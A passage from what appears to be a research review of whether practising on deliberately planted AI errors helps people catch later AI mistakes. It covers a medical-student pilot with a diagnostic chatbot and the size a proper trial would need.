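A brief search found no trial that trained people on planted errors from a current AI system and then tested them on later errors, with or without a warning-only control group. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed did this either. The case for using planted errors with language models therefore depends on the older simulations.

Some experiments contain parts of a trial that would compare practice with planted errors to warnings. Anthis and colleagues showed people planned failures of a diagram-drawing tool, but measured how much they would pay to use it rather than whether they caught its mistakes. In the experiments on counter-explanations, every participant learned of the assistant's errors, so there was no comparison group that hadn't.

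The closest thing to a training course is a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). In the pilot, 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting an AI chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who did worst at first gained the most, though people with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second attempt anyway. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently knew that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

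Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures and cases with a teacher-led discussion. That discussion might have the same effect as a planted error for students who learn that they abandoned the right diagnosis because of a chatbot. But only about one in seven students in the pilot became less accurate, so most would miss this experience unless teachers planted an error.

The pilot had no later test and no comparison group, so it is unknown whether this would protect them later. A proper trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. In the physician trial, about 38 percent of top diagnoses were probably wrong when the recommendation contained an error. Researchers would need about 288 physicians, 144 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 23 percent at a single later error.
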